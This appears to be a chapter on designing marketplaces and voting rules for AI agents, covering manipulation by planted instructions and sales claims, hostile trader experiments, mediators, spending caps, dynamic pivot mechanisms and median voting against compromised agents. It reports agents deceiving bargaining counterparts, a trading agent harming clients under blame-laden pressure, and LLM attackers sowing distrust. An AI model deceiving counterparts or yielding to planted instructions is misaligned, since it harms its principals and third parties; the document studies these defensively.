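| GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B | As vulnerable to planted instructions, and especially vulnerable to false credentials and popularity claims |

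The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and the attacks were fixed in advance. An attacker that could adjust its text after each failure might do better, even against the models that resisted these attacks.

A sales claim can also raise the price an agent is willing to pay. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) gave models two closely matched products and added one sentence to the description of one of them. They then raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. Six kinds of sentence each led the models to choose the product at least 95% of the time at equal prices, but the price increases needed to offset them ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. Testing only at equal prices would have missed these differences.

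Some of that premium may be reasonable, since a real best-seller may be a better product. But the models also paid more when only the wording changed. For example, they preferred a product described as kept by nine out of ten buyers to one described as returned by one in ten.

The wording of a request can also lead an agent to harm its principal's clients. *A Push Down the Mountain* (2026) tested this in a simulated financial market, where another bank sent a trading agent requests that, if granted, could cause losses for clients who had left orders to close their positions at a set price. The agent went along with 5% of neutrally worded requests and 33% of requests that invoked blame, although its own instructions were the same. The clients' simulated losses rose from $0.76 million to $2.81 million. There were only 60 requests with each wording, but the difference in compliance rates is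 unlikely to be due to chance.

Making false statements doesn't always get an agent a better deal. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had pairs of agents bargain over groceries when only one of them knew the other's limit. The informed agents often misled their counterparts. For example, a seller that could have accepted $1.29 called $1.95 a fair price. Yet the uninformed agents got 58% to 70% of the gains from trade, apparently because they opened with ambitious offers and the informed agents conceded. Training agents to earn more from bargaining got them better deals but also made them less honest. A seller that trains its agent only on profit may therefore make it deceptive without intending to.

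### Project Deal

A seller may also get better terms because its agent negotiates better. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let Claude models buy and sell belongings for them. Each employee had a $100 budget and gave an interview of less than ten minutes about what to buy and sell. The agents then negotiated on the company's messaging system without asking the employees for approval. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the actual goods.

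Anthropic ran three other versions of the market at the same time for comparison. In two of the four versions, everybody's agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Among items that sold more than once, an Opus seller received on average $2.68 more for the same item than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median price was only $12. One person bought the same broken bicycle for $65 when an Opus agent sold it and $38 when a Haiku agent did.

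The participants didn't seem to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated deals by Opus 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what Opus got them and 11 preferred what Haiku got them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The sample was small, and all the participants worked for the company that made the models. Even so, a marketplace shouldn't rely on complaints to reveal that some principals are getting worse terms.

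Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no clear effect on prices, so a principal with a weak agent may not be able to compensate through instructions. A more capable model isn't always the better bargainer. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports on 9,840 negotiations between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Among models from the same provider, the stronger one tended to get the larger share of the gains, but Alibaba's most capable model kept only 27% when it sold to other providers' leading models.

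### A mediator and hostile traders

Ng and Shen (2026) tested which rules protect honest traders from hostile ones in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*. Eighteen agents, all using DeepSeek-V3, each produced one of three goods and needed the other two. A unit cost 1 to produce and was worth 3 to an agent that needed it. An agent that made two units and swapped them for one unit of each of the other goods gained 4. But an agent could also agree to a swap, take the other agent's goods and deliver nothing.

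Ng and Shen let agents send messages in every market they tested. They compared a market with no further rules to seven others, running each for 200 rounds. They added 4 hostile traders after round 50, 4 more after round 100 and 8 more after round 150. These traders never delivered what they had promised.

| Rule added | Average gain per honest trader, all 200 rounds | First 50 rounds | Last 50 rounds |
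|---|---|---|---|
| Mediator | 1,556 | 359 | 407 |
| Freedom to drop and add trading partners | 1,352 | 339 | 336 |
| Automatic monitoring, fines and suspensions | 1,288 | 318 | 319 |
| None | 1,209 | 318 | 283 |
| Binding contracts | 1,130 | 271 | 287 |
| Public reputation scores | 1,105 | 283 | 256 |
| Complaints to an adjudicator | 852 | 206 | 189 |
| Paying to punish others | 685 | 189 | 160 |

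The mediator was a neutral part of the marketplace software. If both traders handed it a swap, it exchanged the goods on the agreed terms, so neither could cheat. Using it was free and took one step. Agents used it for 58% of trades, and none cheated in the rest. Ng and Shen suggest that the option to use a mediator discouraged cheating even when agents traded directly.

Contracts were also meant to provide enforcement, but agents had to propose, review and sign them. Many refused or never replied, and agents breached a fifth of the contracts that came due. The market with contracts had 2,717 trades, compared with 12,563 in the market with no added rules. Agents rarely filed complaints because of the fee and the risk of a fine, and they left others to pay for punishments.

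Ng and Shen then replaced the simple hostile traders in the mediated market with language-model agents and tried six sets of instructions. The most damaging attack combined attractive offers that the attackers wouldn't honour with messages that turned honest traders against each other. The messages mentioned real trades but added accusations about motives that nobody could check. Trades between honest agents fell by 28.5% in the 50 rounds after the first attackers arrived. Over the whole run, honest agents gained 13.3% less than they had against the simple hostile traders. Honest agents still gained from trading in every round, so the market didn't collapse.

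These figures are tentative because Ng and Shen ran each condition only once. Their first set of attack instructions raised honest agents' gains by 14%, a change as large as the damage from the strongest attack. They think these attackers accidentally made trading easier, but ordinary variation between runs could also explain part of either result. They also tested the language-model attackers only in the mediated market, so another rule might withstand these attackers better.

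The mediator guarantees delivery on the agreed terms, but it doesn't protect an agent from agreeing to bad ones. If a seller persuades an agent to overpay, the mediator still completes the trade. A real mediator would have to hold payments or goods, check what each side delivers and charge for the work. Participants in the experiment voted on how the mediator should act, but an operator that expects hostile participants should set those rules itself and cancel the trade if only one side agrees to mediation.

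### Collecting offers before an agent sees any

A marketplace could reduce the first-offer advantage by holding all offers until a deadline and then showing them to the agent together. Bansal and colleagues measured the problem but did not test this remedy. The best evidence for it comes from a different task, in which agents answered questions using documents that supported different answers. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) reports that when agents searched for themselves, the order of the first results affected nine of the ten models, by 8 to 66 percentage points. When the agents received all the documents in full at the start, order had no detectable effect on nine of the ten.

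The agent should therefore see complete offers rather than short summaries. In the same experiment, Opus 5 adopted the wrong answer 43% of the time when it hadn't opened the document supporting the right one, but never when it had, even if the wrong answer came first.

A hotel room may sell while an agent waits for the deadline, and sellers have to keep their offers open until then. A single round of offers also leaves out information that haggling would have revealed. In the simulated sales in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), the highest opening offer came from the buyer with the largest budget only 64% of the time, so a seller that chose based on opening offers alone would often have picked the wrong buyer. But participants who know they can make only one offer have more reason to make it a good one, as in a first-price auction.

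Collecting every offer could also recreate the problem of long lists. Ordinary software can remove offers that lack a required feature and keep the few cheapest. This gives whoever writes the filter a lot of influence, so the marketplace should publish the filtering rule. The marketplace can also show the remaining offers to the agent twice, in opposite orders. If the agent's choice changes with the order, the software can pick the cheapest qualifying offer instead.

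### Structured offers in place of free text

In a structured offer, the seller fills in fixed fields, such as the item, price, delivery date and features. If the fields accept only numbers or listed options, the seller can't use them to invent an emergency or plant an instruction. Restricting only the offer isn't enough, because an agent can also be misled by other text it reads. In Microsoft's marketplace, order proposals had a fixed format, but the businesses' descriptions contained the manipulative text.

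Liang and Xu repeated some of their negotiations with numerical offers and no messages. This raised the buyer's share of the gains from 42% to 51% when GPT-5 mini negotiated with itself, but raised the seller's share with Google's two stronger models. Structured offers don't prevent anchoring, since the agents that opened at their own limits were responding to posted orders. In Hoshino and colleagues' matching experiments, formal rules were generally more dependable than free negotiation, but the rules replaced the whole procedure, not just the message format.

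Agents that can't talk to sellers might miss things a business hasn't listed, such as whether it can change a dish. As a compromise, one model could talk to sellers and fill in the fields, while a second model, which never sees the conversation, makes the choice. A seller could still mislead the first model, and can lie in a field as easily as in a sentence. The marketplace should therefore ask the seller to confirm the completed fields and treat them as binding. The sources discussed here do not test this arrangement.

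### Limits and checks outside the agent

A spending limit, like the bid cap in the second-price auction, works best when it is enforced in the payment system, where a seller's text can't change it. Every agent in every version of Project Deal's market had a budget, so the experiment doesn't show how much the budgets helped. A misleading claim could still persuade an agent with a $150 limit to pay $121 for $100 headphones.

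The agent doesn't always need to know the spending limit. In Project Deal, one buyer's agent announced in its listing that it had up to $100 to spend on a bicycle. If the exact limit is stored only in the payment system, the agent can't reveal it, though it may waste time negotiating deals that the system rejects.

Software can also check whether a deal is worth making. In Liang and Xu's negotiations, the weakest models agreed to contracts that lost money for one side 19.2% of the time. Mid-range models did so 0.6% of the time, and the strongest never did. Liang and Xu recommend an automatic profit check for the weaker models, although they didn't test one. In Microsoft's marketplace, a similar check would refuse any purchase that lacked a required feature or cost more than V. It would refuse the $7 restaurant without outdoor seating, even though a spending limit would allow it. But the principal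 has to state its requirements and value accurately, which is harder for a holiday than for a standard machine part.

Principals can approve purchases before their agents make them. One participant in Project Deal ended up with a snowboard identical to one he already owned, which he would probably have caught if the agent had asked first. With 186 deals among 69 people, each person would have had to approve about five. Approving every purchase would be impractical for an advertiser in thousands of auctions a day. Approval would also catch unwanted items more reliably than bad prices, because the participants noticed little about their terms.

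### Cooling-off periods and refunds

A cooling-off period lets a principal cancel a purchase for any reason within a set time, while a refund rule returns the money if the purchase doesn't match the offer. Both remain proposals for agent markets. Bansal and colleagues mention refunds only as a possible addition to their marketplace.

Refunds can discourage misleading offers if enough buyers claim them. Suppose a seller earns m on each misleading sale that stands and loses k on each one it has to refund. If buyers reclaim a share r of these sales, the seller's average profit is

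(1 − r)m − rk.

If a seller earns $4 on each misleading sale that stands and loses $2 on each one it refunds, it loses money overall only if buyers get refunds on more than two thirds of those sales. Principals who don't notice a bad deal won't ask for their money back. A marketplace could increase the share of sales refunded by comparing each delivery with the binding fields of the offer and issuing refunds automatically. This would work for a missing feature, but not for an excessive price that the agent agreed to.

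A cooling-off period also protects against excessive prices, but only if somebody reviews the purchase. The agent that made the purchase may still have the seller's text in its memory and approve the purchase again, so the reviewer should be the principal or a separate model that sees only the offer and the principal's request. Much of the burden falls on sellers, who can't count on a sale until the period ends. Buyers' agents could also order from three sellers and cancel two of the orders. A cancellation fee would discourage this, but it would also make honest cancellations more expensive. For a restaurant meal, the period has to end before the kitchen starts cooking.

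Either rule fails if the seller has disappeared with the money. The marketplace can prevent this by holding the payment until the refund period ends, but honest sellers then have to wait for their money. It could pay sellers with high reputation scores sooner, but this would give sellers another reason to inflate their scores.

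## Allocating repeatedly when participants' values change

A spending limit or a refund rule applies to each purchase separately, but some purchases change what later ones are worth. A firm that rents a specialised computer for a month may adapt its software to the machine, which makes a second month more valuable to that firm. Selling each month to whichever firm values that month most can therefore allocate the computer to the wrong firm.

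*Dynamic mechanism design* studies repeated allocation among participants whose values change. Participants report their situation in every period, and the mechanism then sets that period's allocation and payments. The designer can't see a participant's situation but knows how likely each later value is, given the present situation and the allocation. *On Incentive Compatibility in Dynamic Mechanism Design With Exit Option* (Zhang and Zhu, 2019) gives the example of advertisers who learn from past advertisements how profitable a click is.

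A dynamic mechanism is worth its extra complexity only when today's allocation affects later values. Otherwise, the best allocation gives each item to the principal that values it most at the time, and a second-price auction in each period does this if agents bid their current values.

### One machine for two months

Suppose a platform rents out one machine for two months, and principals A and B want it. B values it at 7 in each month. A values it at 6 in the first month. In the second month, A values it at 10 if A used it in the first month, and at 2 otherwise.

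| First month | Second month | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | 6 + 10 = 16 |
| B | B | 7 + 7 = 14 |
| A | B | 6 + 7 = 13 |
| B | A | 7 + 2 = 9 |

In second-price auctions where agents bid their current values, B wins the first month at a price of 6 and the second at a price of 2. Welfare is 14, which is 2 less than it could be.

The problem remains even when agents plan ahead. If A wins the first month, it will gain 3 in the second, so it bids up to 9 for the first. B will gain 5 in the second month if A hasn't used the machine, so B bids up to 12 and wins again. Much of B's bid reflects the benefit of facing a weaker rival in the second month, which lowers the price B pays but adds nothing to the total value.

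### The dynamic pivot mechanism

Bergemann and Välimäki (2010), in *The Dynamic Pivot Mechanism*, extend VCG payments to this setting. Their mechanism maximises the total value over all periods, with each period counting δ times as much as the one before. Each participant pays what its presence costs the others, including the effect on their future. Let a* be the allocation that the mechanism chooses in this period, and a₋ᵢ the one that would be best without participant i. Let W₋ᵢ(a) be the most that the others could expect to obtain among themselves from the next period on, after allocation a. Participant i then pays

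pᵢ = Σⱼ [vⱼ(a₋ᵢ) − vⱼ(a*)] + δ[W₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ) − W₋ᵢ(a*)],

where the sum runs over all the other participants j.

In the example, both months count equally, so δ is 1. Without A, B would have the machine in both months. When A takes the first month, B loses 7, and the second month's value to B doesn't change, so A pays 7. A pays 7 again in the second month.

| | First month | Second month | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
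| A's value | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| A's payment | 7 | 7 | 14 |
| A's gain | −1 | 3 | 2 |

B can't profit by exaggerating. If it took the first month, A would lose 6 at once, and A's value for the second month would fall from 10 to 2. B would therefore pay 14 for the first month and 2 for the second, or 16 in total for two months that it values at 14 together.

Honesty is best for the same reason as in a VCG auction, except that the total value now covers all present and future periods.

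The exact guarantee is *periodic ex post* incentive compatibility. In every period, if the others report honestly, honest reporting is a participant's best choice regardless of what has happened before and of the others' current situations. The guarantee is called "periodic" because a participant may later learn that a different report would have been better for it. Participants also never expect to do better by leaving, and the operator never has to add money.

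These payments conflict with the outside cap recommended for a single auction. A cap at A's current value of 6 would block the first payment of 7 and so prevent the best allocation. A's principal could instead limit total spending to 16 over the two months, but an altered agent could then waste much more in the first month.

The payments can also look wrong to anyone used to second-price auctions. Suppose three agents each need a machine for one period. They value finishing immediately at 10, 6 and 3, and each period of delay reduces these values by 10%. The first agent delays each of the others by one period, so it pays only the value they lose, 0.87, whereas in a single second-price auction it would pay 6.

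Prices can also exceed every rival's current value. Suppose a machine is available in every period and δ is 0.9. A's rivals are B, who always values it at 7, and C, who will learn after one use whether its value is permanently 14 or zero, with equal probability. Both rivals expect a value of 7 from the next period. But without A, the platform could try C once and then keep the better of the two, for a discounted average of 10.15 per period. A therefore pays 10.15 for each period it wins.

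### The team mechanism

Athey and Segal (2013), in *An Efficient Dynamic Mechanism*, achieve the same allocation with different payments. In their team mechanism, each participant receives the value that all the others report getting in that period:

yᵢ = Σⱼ vⱼ(a*), where the sum again leaves out i.

Every participant's gain is then the total value of the allocation, so they all want the mechanism to maximise it. With private values, the mechanism gives the same periodic ex post guarantee as the pivot rule, but it is more expensive for the platform. In the example, the platform pays B 16 and collects nothing from A, whereas under the pivot rule it collects 14.

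Yoon (2021), in *Dynamic mechanism design*, shows that the team mechanism and the pivot rule are two versions of one rule. If any pattern of values is possible, every efficient mechanism with the periodic ex post guarantee gives each participant the others' total value minus an amount that its own report can't affect. A designer who requires efficiency and this form of honesty can change only that amount. The team mechanism sets it to zero, and the pivot rule sets it to the total value the others could have had without the participant.

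Athey and Segal also give a balanced version, in which participants pay only each other. It requires that each participant's private information changes independently of the others', and its guarantee is only Bayesian. Let γᵢ be the change that participant i's new report makes to the total value the others can expect. With n participants, i receives γᵢ and pays an equal share of what the others receive, so its net transfer is

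yᵢ = γᵢ − Σⱼ γⱼ/(n − 1).

Suppose A used the machine in the first month, and its value for the second month is equally likely to be 10 or 4. Only A learns which. B still values the month at 7, so before A reports, B expects 3.5 on average. If A reports 10, A gets the machine and pays B 3.5 for the expected value B has lost. If A reports 4, B gets the machine and pays A 3.5.

A gains more by telling the truth than by lying, whether its real value is 10 (6.5 versus 3.5) or 4 (3.5 versus 0.5). The payments average zero as long as the two values are equally likely. If an update raised the probability of 10 to 90%, A would pay B 2.8 on average.

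Honesty can be fragile in the balanced mechanism even when the probabilities are correct. *A Robust Efficient Dynamic Mechanism* (Csóka, 2021) describes a large group that should approve a project only if two members, Blue and Red, both turn out to value it highly. In that case, each of them would gain 4 from approval and a third member would lose 6. In each round, Blue and Red report the probability that their own value will be high. Because everyone except Blue would lose a combined 2 from approval, Blue pays for any increase in its reported probability and is paid for any decrease, at a price of twice Red's previous report. The same rule applies to Red, using Blue's previous report.

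If Red and Blue both alternate between reporting 0 and 1, they buy when the price is 0 and sell when it is 2, mostly at the expense of the rest of the group. They don't need to plan this together, because once Red reports 0, Blue's next increase is free.

Csóka repairs the mechanism by processing the reports one at a time, so that each payment reflects the reports already made in the same round. Those who gain from a report pay a corresponding amount and those who lose from it receive one, instead of everybody sharing the cost equally. If the mechanism averages over all possible orders, Blue and Red buy and sell at the same price and their scheme earns nothing. Each honest participant then has a guaranteed expected payoff whatever the others do. These guarantees add up to the highest possible total, so a group can't gain by colluding either. The main remaining weakness is that everybody's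 initial situation has to be public.

### When another agent changes between periods

Under the pivot rule, an honest bidder can lose money because somebody else's agent has changed, which can't happen in a second-price auction with private values. Suppose A values the first month at 6 and pays 7 for it, and an attack then makes B's agent report 12 for the second month. B wins the second month and pays 10, although its principal values it at 7. A pays nothing in the second month but has already lost 1 in the first. If A had known about the attack in advance, it would have done better to understate its value in the first month.

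So ex post and dominant-strategy guarantees no longer coincide, although they do with private values in a single period. The platform could reject the report of 12 here because B's value is always 7 under the known law, but it couldn't if B's true value sometimes rose to 12.

Csóka's rule would compensate A. If A's and B's initial situations are public, the mechanism starts from the plan in which A has both months and pays nothing. When B reported 12, A would lose the 10 it expected from the second month, so B would have to pay A 10. A would end up with its guaranteed 16, and B's principal would lose 3 under either rule.

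These mechanisms also assume private values. *Dynamic Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations* (Nath, Zoeter and colleagues, 2015) considers hospitals that send scans to outside specialists, where the value of the work depends on both the difficulty of the case and the specialist's skill. When values are interdependent like this, in general no mechanism that sets the allocation and the payments at the same time can be both efficient and truthful. The paper therefore uses two stages. Participants first report their situations and the mechanism assigns the work, then they report the value they actually received before anybody pays. This mechanism requires that participants who weren't chosen have no effect on that value.

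### When use changes what a participant wants

In the example, A's later value of 10 came from a real improvement, such as adapted software. But using something can change what a person wants. Zhang and Zhu mention free trials of newspapers, video services and food delivery, which businesses offer partly because they expect customers to form habits. The standard model treats such a habit like any other change in value.

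*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) introduces a model that keeps the two sets of preferences apart. An ordinary *Markov decision process*, the usual model of decisions over time, has one reward function R(s, a, s′), which gives the value of moving from state s to state s′ after action a. A *Dynamic Reward MDP* has a family of reward functions, one for each set of preferences θ that a person might have. The same event can then have two values:

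R_θ(s, a, s′) ≠ R_θ′(s, a, s′).

If using the machine changes A's tastes, a second month is worth 10 by A's new preferences but only 2 by its original ones.

| Who has the machine | Total by A's preferences at the time | Total by A's original preferences |
|---|---|---|
| A in both months | 16 | 8 |
| B in both months | 14 | 14 |

The efficient allocation therefore depends on which preferences count, a question that also arises when agents vote repeatedly. No payment rule can answer it.

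The honesty guarantee also depends on the answer, because reporting honestly is best only for a principal that accepts its future preferences as its own. If A reports honestly, it pays 14 under the pivot rule for something worth 8 by its original preferences. By those preferences, A would do better to report a value of 3 for the first month. Its total would then appear to be 13, and B would get both months.

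*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* shows that existing methods for aligning AI systems may systematically reward questionable influence when preferences can change. A market that maximises the value participants report at the time has the same weakness. Suppose A's second month would be worth 7 after ordinary use, but the platform can raise this to 9 with frequent reminders. Giving A both months would then be worth 15 instead of 13, and A would replace B as the efficient winner.

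When an AI agent reports values for its principal, using a service might change only the agent. A seller's messages could remain in the agent's memory and lead it to report 10 for the second month, while its principal still values that month at 2. The platform would see the same two reports, 6 and then 10, as it would if the first month had really made the second more valuable to the principal. It could ask the principal directly, before the first month, what a second month would be worth with and without earlier use. This wouldn't settle every case, because people are glad to have acquired some of their tastes.

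A designer can also make it harder for some outcomes to win. *Automated Design of Affine Maximizer Mechanisms in Dynamic Settings* (Curry, Thoma et al., 2024) studies mechanisms that add a fixed bonus or penalty to particular outcomes before choosing the best. Participants report once, at the start, and honesty remains the best strategy because reports don't affect the bonuses or penalties. In the example, a penalty of 3 for letting A form the habit would lower A's total to 13, so B would get both months. The designer still has to decide which changes deserve a penalty.

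Payments can also change participants' preferences. Hwang and Bowles (2017) point out that mechanism design normally assumes that incentives work only by changing costs and benefits. In *Social Preferences and Public Economics*, Bowles and Hwang (2008) analyse contributions to a public good when a payment may strengthen or weaken people's willingness to contribute for its own sake. They find that a planner who accounts for this effect should sometimes use stronger incentives, and sometimes weaker ones, than a planner who ignores it.

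Suppose contributing costs a person 6, and a sense of duty makes it worth 4 to them. A planner who ignores the effect of payment on duty would offer slightly more than 2. If any payment halves the sense of duty, that offer is too low, and the planner has to pay slightly more than 4 or accept that the person won't contribute. Bowles and Hwang study people, but the same effect could influence AI agents through the people who write their instructions. For example, if a marketplace fined late deliveries, principals might tell their agents that lateness is acceptable at that price.

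### When nobody knows how values will change

Bergemann and Välimäki assume that everyone knows from the beginning how likely participants' situations are to change in each possible way, and that each participant's situation changes independently of the others'. A provider that replaces a model can break both assumptions. There may be no data on how the new model values things, and every agent built on the old model changes at once.

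A replacement with a known probability causes no such difficulty. Suppose that with probability q, a provider replaces A's agent after the first month, the adapted software stops working, and A's second month is worth only 2. B would then take the second month. Starting with A gives an average total of

6 + 10(1 − q) + 7q = 16 − 3q,

compared with 14 for giving B both months. A should therefore go first if q is below two thirds. Under the pivot rule, A's expected gain is 2 − 3q, which is positive in exactly the same cases. But if nobody can estimate q, the mechanism can't make this comparison. Starting with A raises welfare by 2 if the software keeps working and lowers it by 1 if it doesn't.

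Participants may also know more than the designer. If the provider has told A privately that it will replace the model, A knows that q is 1. If A honestly reports a value of 6, the platform, still using its old forecast, gives A the first month and charges 7. A then loses 1, so it has a reason to understate its value. A principal that expects an update to make later use more valuable has a reason to overstate its value.

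A platform could try to learn from past trading how participants' values change. Curry and colleagues note that earlier designs assumed the best policy was available, while some later ones learn it from data. However, records of the old model may be of little use for predicting the new one. Agents that expect the platform to learn from their reports also have another reason to distort them.

A second-price auction in each period needs no forecast, and it works with an outside cap at the principal's current value. In the example, however, it lowers welfare by 2, and agents that plan ahead still have a reason to bid above their current values. The auction is the safer choice when providers replace models often or without notice, especially if today's winner has little effect on later values. It also gives a seller less credit for creating a habit, because the prospect of creating one affects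 the first month's allocation only if the agents bid for it.

Under a long lease, the principals do the forecasting. If the platform sold both months together in a second-price auction, A would bid 16, B would bid 14, and A would win at 14, as under the pivot rule. Bergemann and Välimäki note that a one-time mechanism can be efficient when participants have all their information at the start, but not when more arrives later. If A's adapted software stopped working, A would still hold the second month, which would be worth 2 to A and 7 to B. A could resell the month to B but would still lose at least 1 overall.

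The pivot rule has an advantage if the platform may need to switch to ordinary auctions when a provider announces a replacement, because the operator has to commit only to the current period's payments. A participant that can no longer affect the allocation neither pays nor receives anything. Other payment schedules with the same total would let A pay all 14 in the second month, when its new agent might no longer want the machine. Even under the pivot rule, a switch after the first month could leave A with its initial loss of 1, so the platform might have to compensate principals who had paid for a future advantage.

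## Combining reports when some agents are compromised or duplicated

The markets described so far can give different principals different things, but sometimes a group of agents has to choose one outcome for everybody, such as a delivery deadline, the budget for a shared service or the company that provides it. *Social choice* theory studies such decisions. Groups often make them without payments, so the voting rule itself has to limit the harm from bad reports. These reports can come from *compromised* agents, whose altered objectives no longer serve their principals, or from extra agents that one principal has registered to gain more influence.

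### Honest voting with three or more options

Suppose nine agents choose a shared cloud provider, and the provider with the most votes wins. Four agents rank A first, three rank B first, and two rank C first, B second and A last. If everyone votes honestly, A wins with 4 votes. If the two agents that prefer C vote for B instead, B wins with 5 votes, and those two agents get a provider they prefer to A.

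The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem implies that changing the voting rule can't fully solve this problem. Suppose there are at least three options, agents may rank them in any order, and every option wins for some combination of rankings. If a rule uses no randomness and honesty is always every agent's best strategy, the rule must be a dictatorship, in which one particular agent's favourite always wins. A dictatorship is easy to attack, since an attacker need only alter that agent.

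With only two options, majority voting is truthful. With more, two ways around the theorem are to use payments, as VCG does, and to limit the rankings that agents can have. Preferences are *single-peaked* if the options lie on a line and each agent likes an option less the further it is from their ideal point in either direction. Preferences over a deadline or a budget often look like this. The economist Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that choosing the median of the reported ideal points is truthful when preferences are single-peaked.

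### What one false report can do to a median

Suppose five agents report ideal budgets of 2, 3, 5, 8 and 9. The median is 5 and the mean is 5.4. If the group uses the mean, the agent that wants 9 can get it by reporting 27. If the group uses the median, any report of 5 or more from that agent leaves the outcome at 5, and a lower report moves it further from 9.

The median also limits the effect of a compromised agent. If the report of 9 becomes 100, the mean rises to 23.6, but the median stays at 5. Whatever value a single compromised agent reports, the median must lie between the middle two of the other four reports.

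| Altered report | Other reports | Possible medians |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3, 5, 8, 9 | 5 to 8 |
| 3 | 2, 5, 8, 9 | 5 to 8 |
| 5 | 2, 3, 8, 9 | 3 to 8 |
| 8 | 2, 3, 5, 9 | 3 to 5 |
| 9 | 2, 3, 5, 8 | 3 to 5 |

So if one report is altered, the median stays between 3 and 8. In general, when an odd number n of reports is sorted in increasing order, the median is in position (n + 1)/2. Altering k reports can move it at most to the value k positions higher or lower. In the example, two altered reports can move the median only as far as 2 or 9, but three are a majority and can move it anywhere.

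This protection is weak when opinions are divided. With reports of 0, 0, 0, 10 and 10, changing one 0 to 10 moves the median from 0 to 10 but the mean only from 4 to 6. The median also does not reflect how strongly agents feel. If each principal's loss is the square of its distance from the outcome, the group's total loss is 200 at the original median of 0 and 120 at the original mean of 4.

The median can also fail when a group decides several things at once. Suppose three principals each want to spend 1 on a different project and nothing on the other two. The median for each project is 0, so none is funded. If principals judge outcomes by straight-line distance from their ideal, all three would prefer to spend a third on each project.

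A designer might instead drop the highest and lowest reports and average the rest. This gives about 5.3 in the example, whether the last report is 9 or 100. But the rule isn't truthful, because the agent that wants 8 could report 100 and raise the outcome to about 5.7.

Moulin's result also covers medians that include fixed reports chosen by the designer. If the designer adds four reports of 5, the outcome leaves 5 only when all five agents report values above 5 or all report values below 5. Four compromised agents therefore can't move the outcome without the fifth, but one compromised agent can block a change that the other four want.

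### Fault-tolerant implementation

The median keeps the outcome near the right one. Eliaz (2002), in *Fault Tolerant Implementation*, asks when a group can get exactly the right outcome even if up to k participants are *faulty*, meaning they may do anything, by mistake or on purpose. Nobody knows which participants are faulty or how many, only that there are at most k.

His definition has two parts. First, every non-faulty participant's recommended action aᵢ* must be its best choice whatever the faulty ones do, as long as the others follow their recommendations. If M is any group of at most k others and R is everyone else, then

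uᵢ(aᵢ*, a*_R, a_M) ≥ uᵢ(aᵢ, a*_R, a_M)

for every alternative action aᵢ and everything that M might do. With k = 0 this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium, and with k = n − 1 it requires dominant strategies. Second, the outcome must still be right after any k participants depart from their recommended actions. A second-price auction passes the first part but fails the second, as the earlier example of an altered agent showed.

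Eliaz proves that a group of at least three can achieve this if k is less than n/2 − 1. Five agents can therefore tolerate one faulty agent, ten can tolerate three, and a hundred can tolerate 48. The rule that says which outcomes are right must also meet two conditions:

- *No veto power*: if at least n − 1 participants consider an outcome best, it must count as right.
- *k-monotonicity*: suppose an outcome stops being right when preferences change. There must then be some alternative that at least k + 1 participants originally liked no better than that outcome, and at least one of them must now prefer the alternative.

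The second condition ensures that a group large enough to include a non-faulty member can challenge a wrong outcome. In Eliaz's mechanism, each participant announces everybody's preferences, an outcome and a number. With five participants and k = 1, the rules are:

1. If at least four make the same announcement about preferences and the outcome, and that outcome is right for those preferences, it is chosen.
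2. If exactly three do, their outcome still wins unless the other two jointly propose another that, according to the majority's announcement, neither of them prefers. In that case, the proposal wins.
3. Otherwise, whoever announced the largest number chooses.

At least one of the two challengers in the second rule is non-faulty. If the majority has described preferences correctly, that challenger has nothing to gain by challenging, so a challenge succeeds only when the description is wrong. The third rule makes other disagreements unstable, because almost everyone would want to announce a larger number.

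The mechanism can reach the right outcome for a principal with a compromised agent because the other agents know what that principal wants. This is a demanding assumption, as agents in most markets don't know each other's values. The mechanism can also have undesirable Nash equilibria that are not fault-tolerant. A mechanism designed for a particular k may fail for a smaller k, so a designer can't simply choose a large k to be safe.

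Later work relaxes some of the conditions. Doghmi and Ziad (2009) find that k-monotonicity alone is sufficient in exchange economies with single-peaked preferences. *Direct Implementation* proposes a simpler mechanism for which fault tolerance predicts honest announcements if there are at least five participants and all are averse to white lies.

### How many votes an attacker has to change

A designer can measure how secure a result is by its *margin of victory*, the smallest number of votes that somebody would have to change to produce a different winner. In the related *bribery* problem, each vote has a price, and the question is whether an attacker with a limited budget can make a chosen option win. For AI agents, the price could be the cost of hacking or misleading an agent.

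Suppose 100 agents vote, with 45 for A, 38 for B and 17 for C, and the option with the most votes wins. Moving one vote from A to B closes the gap by two, so four changes are enough for B to win 42 to 41. The margin of victory is therefore 4. If the attacker can change only votes for C, it needs eight changes, because each closes the gap by one.

Counting agents can make a result look safer than it is. If four of A's supporters use the same model, one faulty update to that model could change the winner. The designer should therefore also count how many separate models or providers would have to fail to change the result.

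For some voting rules, such as the single transferable vote, finding the smallest set of votes an attacker must change to alter the result is NP-hard, but this is weak protection. NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and many real elections have few options and are easy to analyse. An attacker also doesn't need the smallest set, only one it is able to change, and might find it by trial and error on a computer. The same hardness can prevent an honest designer from calculating the margin. It also doesn't prevent a faulty update from changing a result by accident.

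### Voting repeatedly as preferences change

The result of one vote may change what agents want in the next one. In *Dynamic Social Choice with Evolving Preferences*, Parkes and Procaccia (2013) give the example of an online campaign group whose members' priorities shift after each campaign. They model this as a Markov decision process in which the state is every agent's current ranking of the options and the action is the option chosen. The probabilities of each agent's next ranking are known and depend on its current ranking and the chosen option. A policy that picks an option for each state is then a voting rule.

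The designer chooses a reward to maximise over time, such as 1 whenever the group picks an option that beats every other in a majority vote (a *Condorcet winner*). Maximising the reward alone can produce an unacceptable rule. For example, a designer rewarded for choosing its own favourite would always choose it. Parkes and Procaccia therefore look for the best policy that also meets a standard fairness requirement, such as always choosing a Condorcet winner if there is one, or never choosing an option when everybody prefers a particular alternative.

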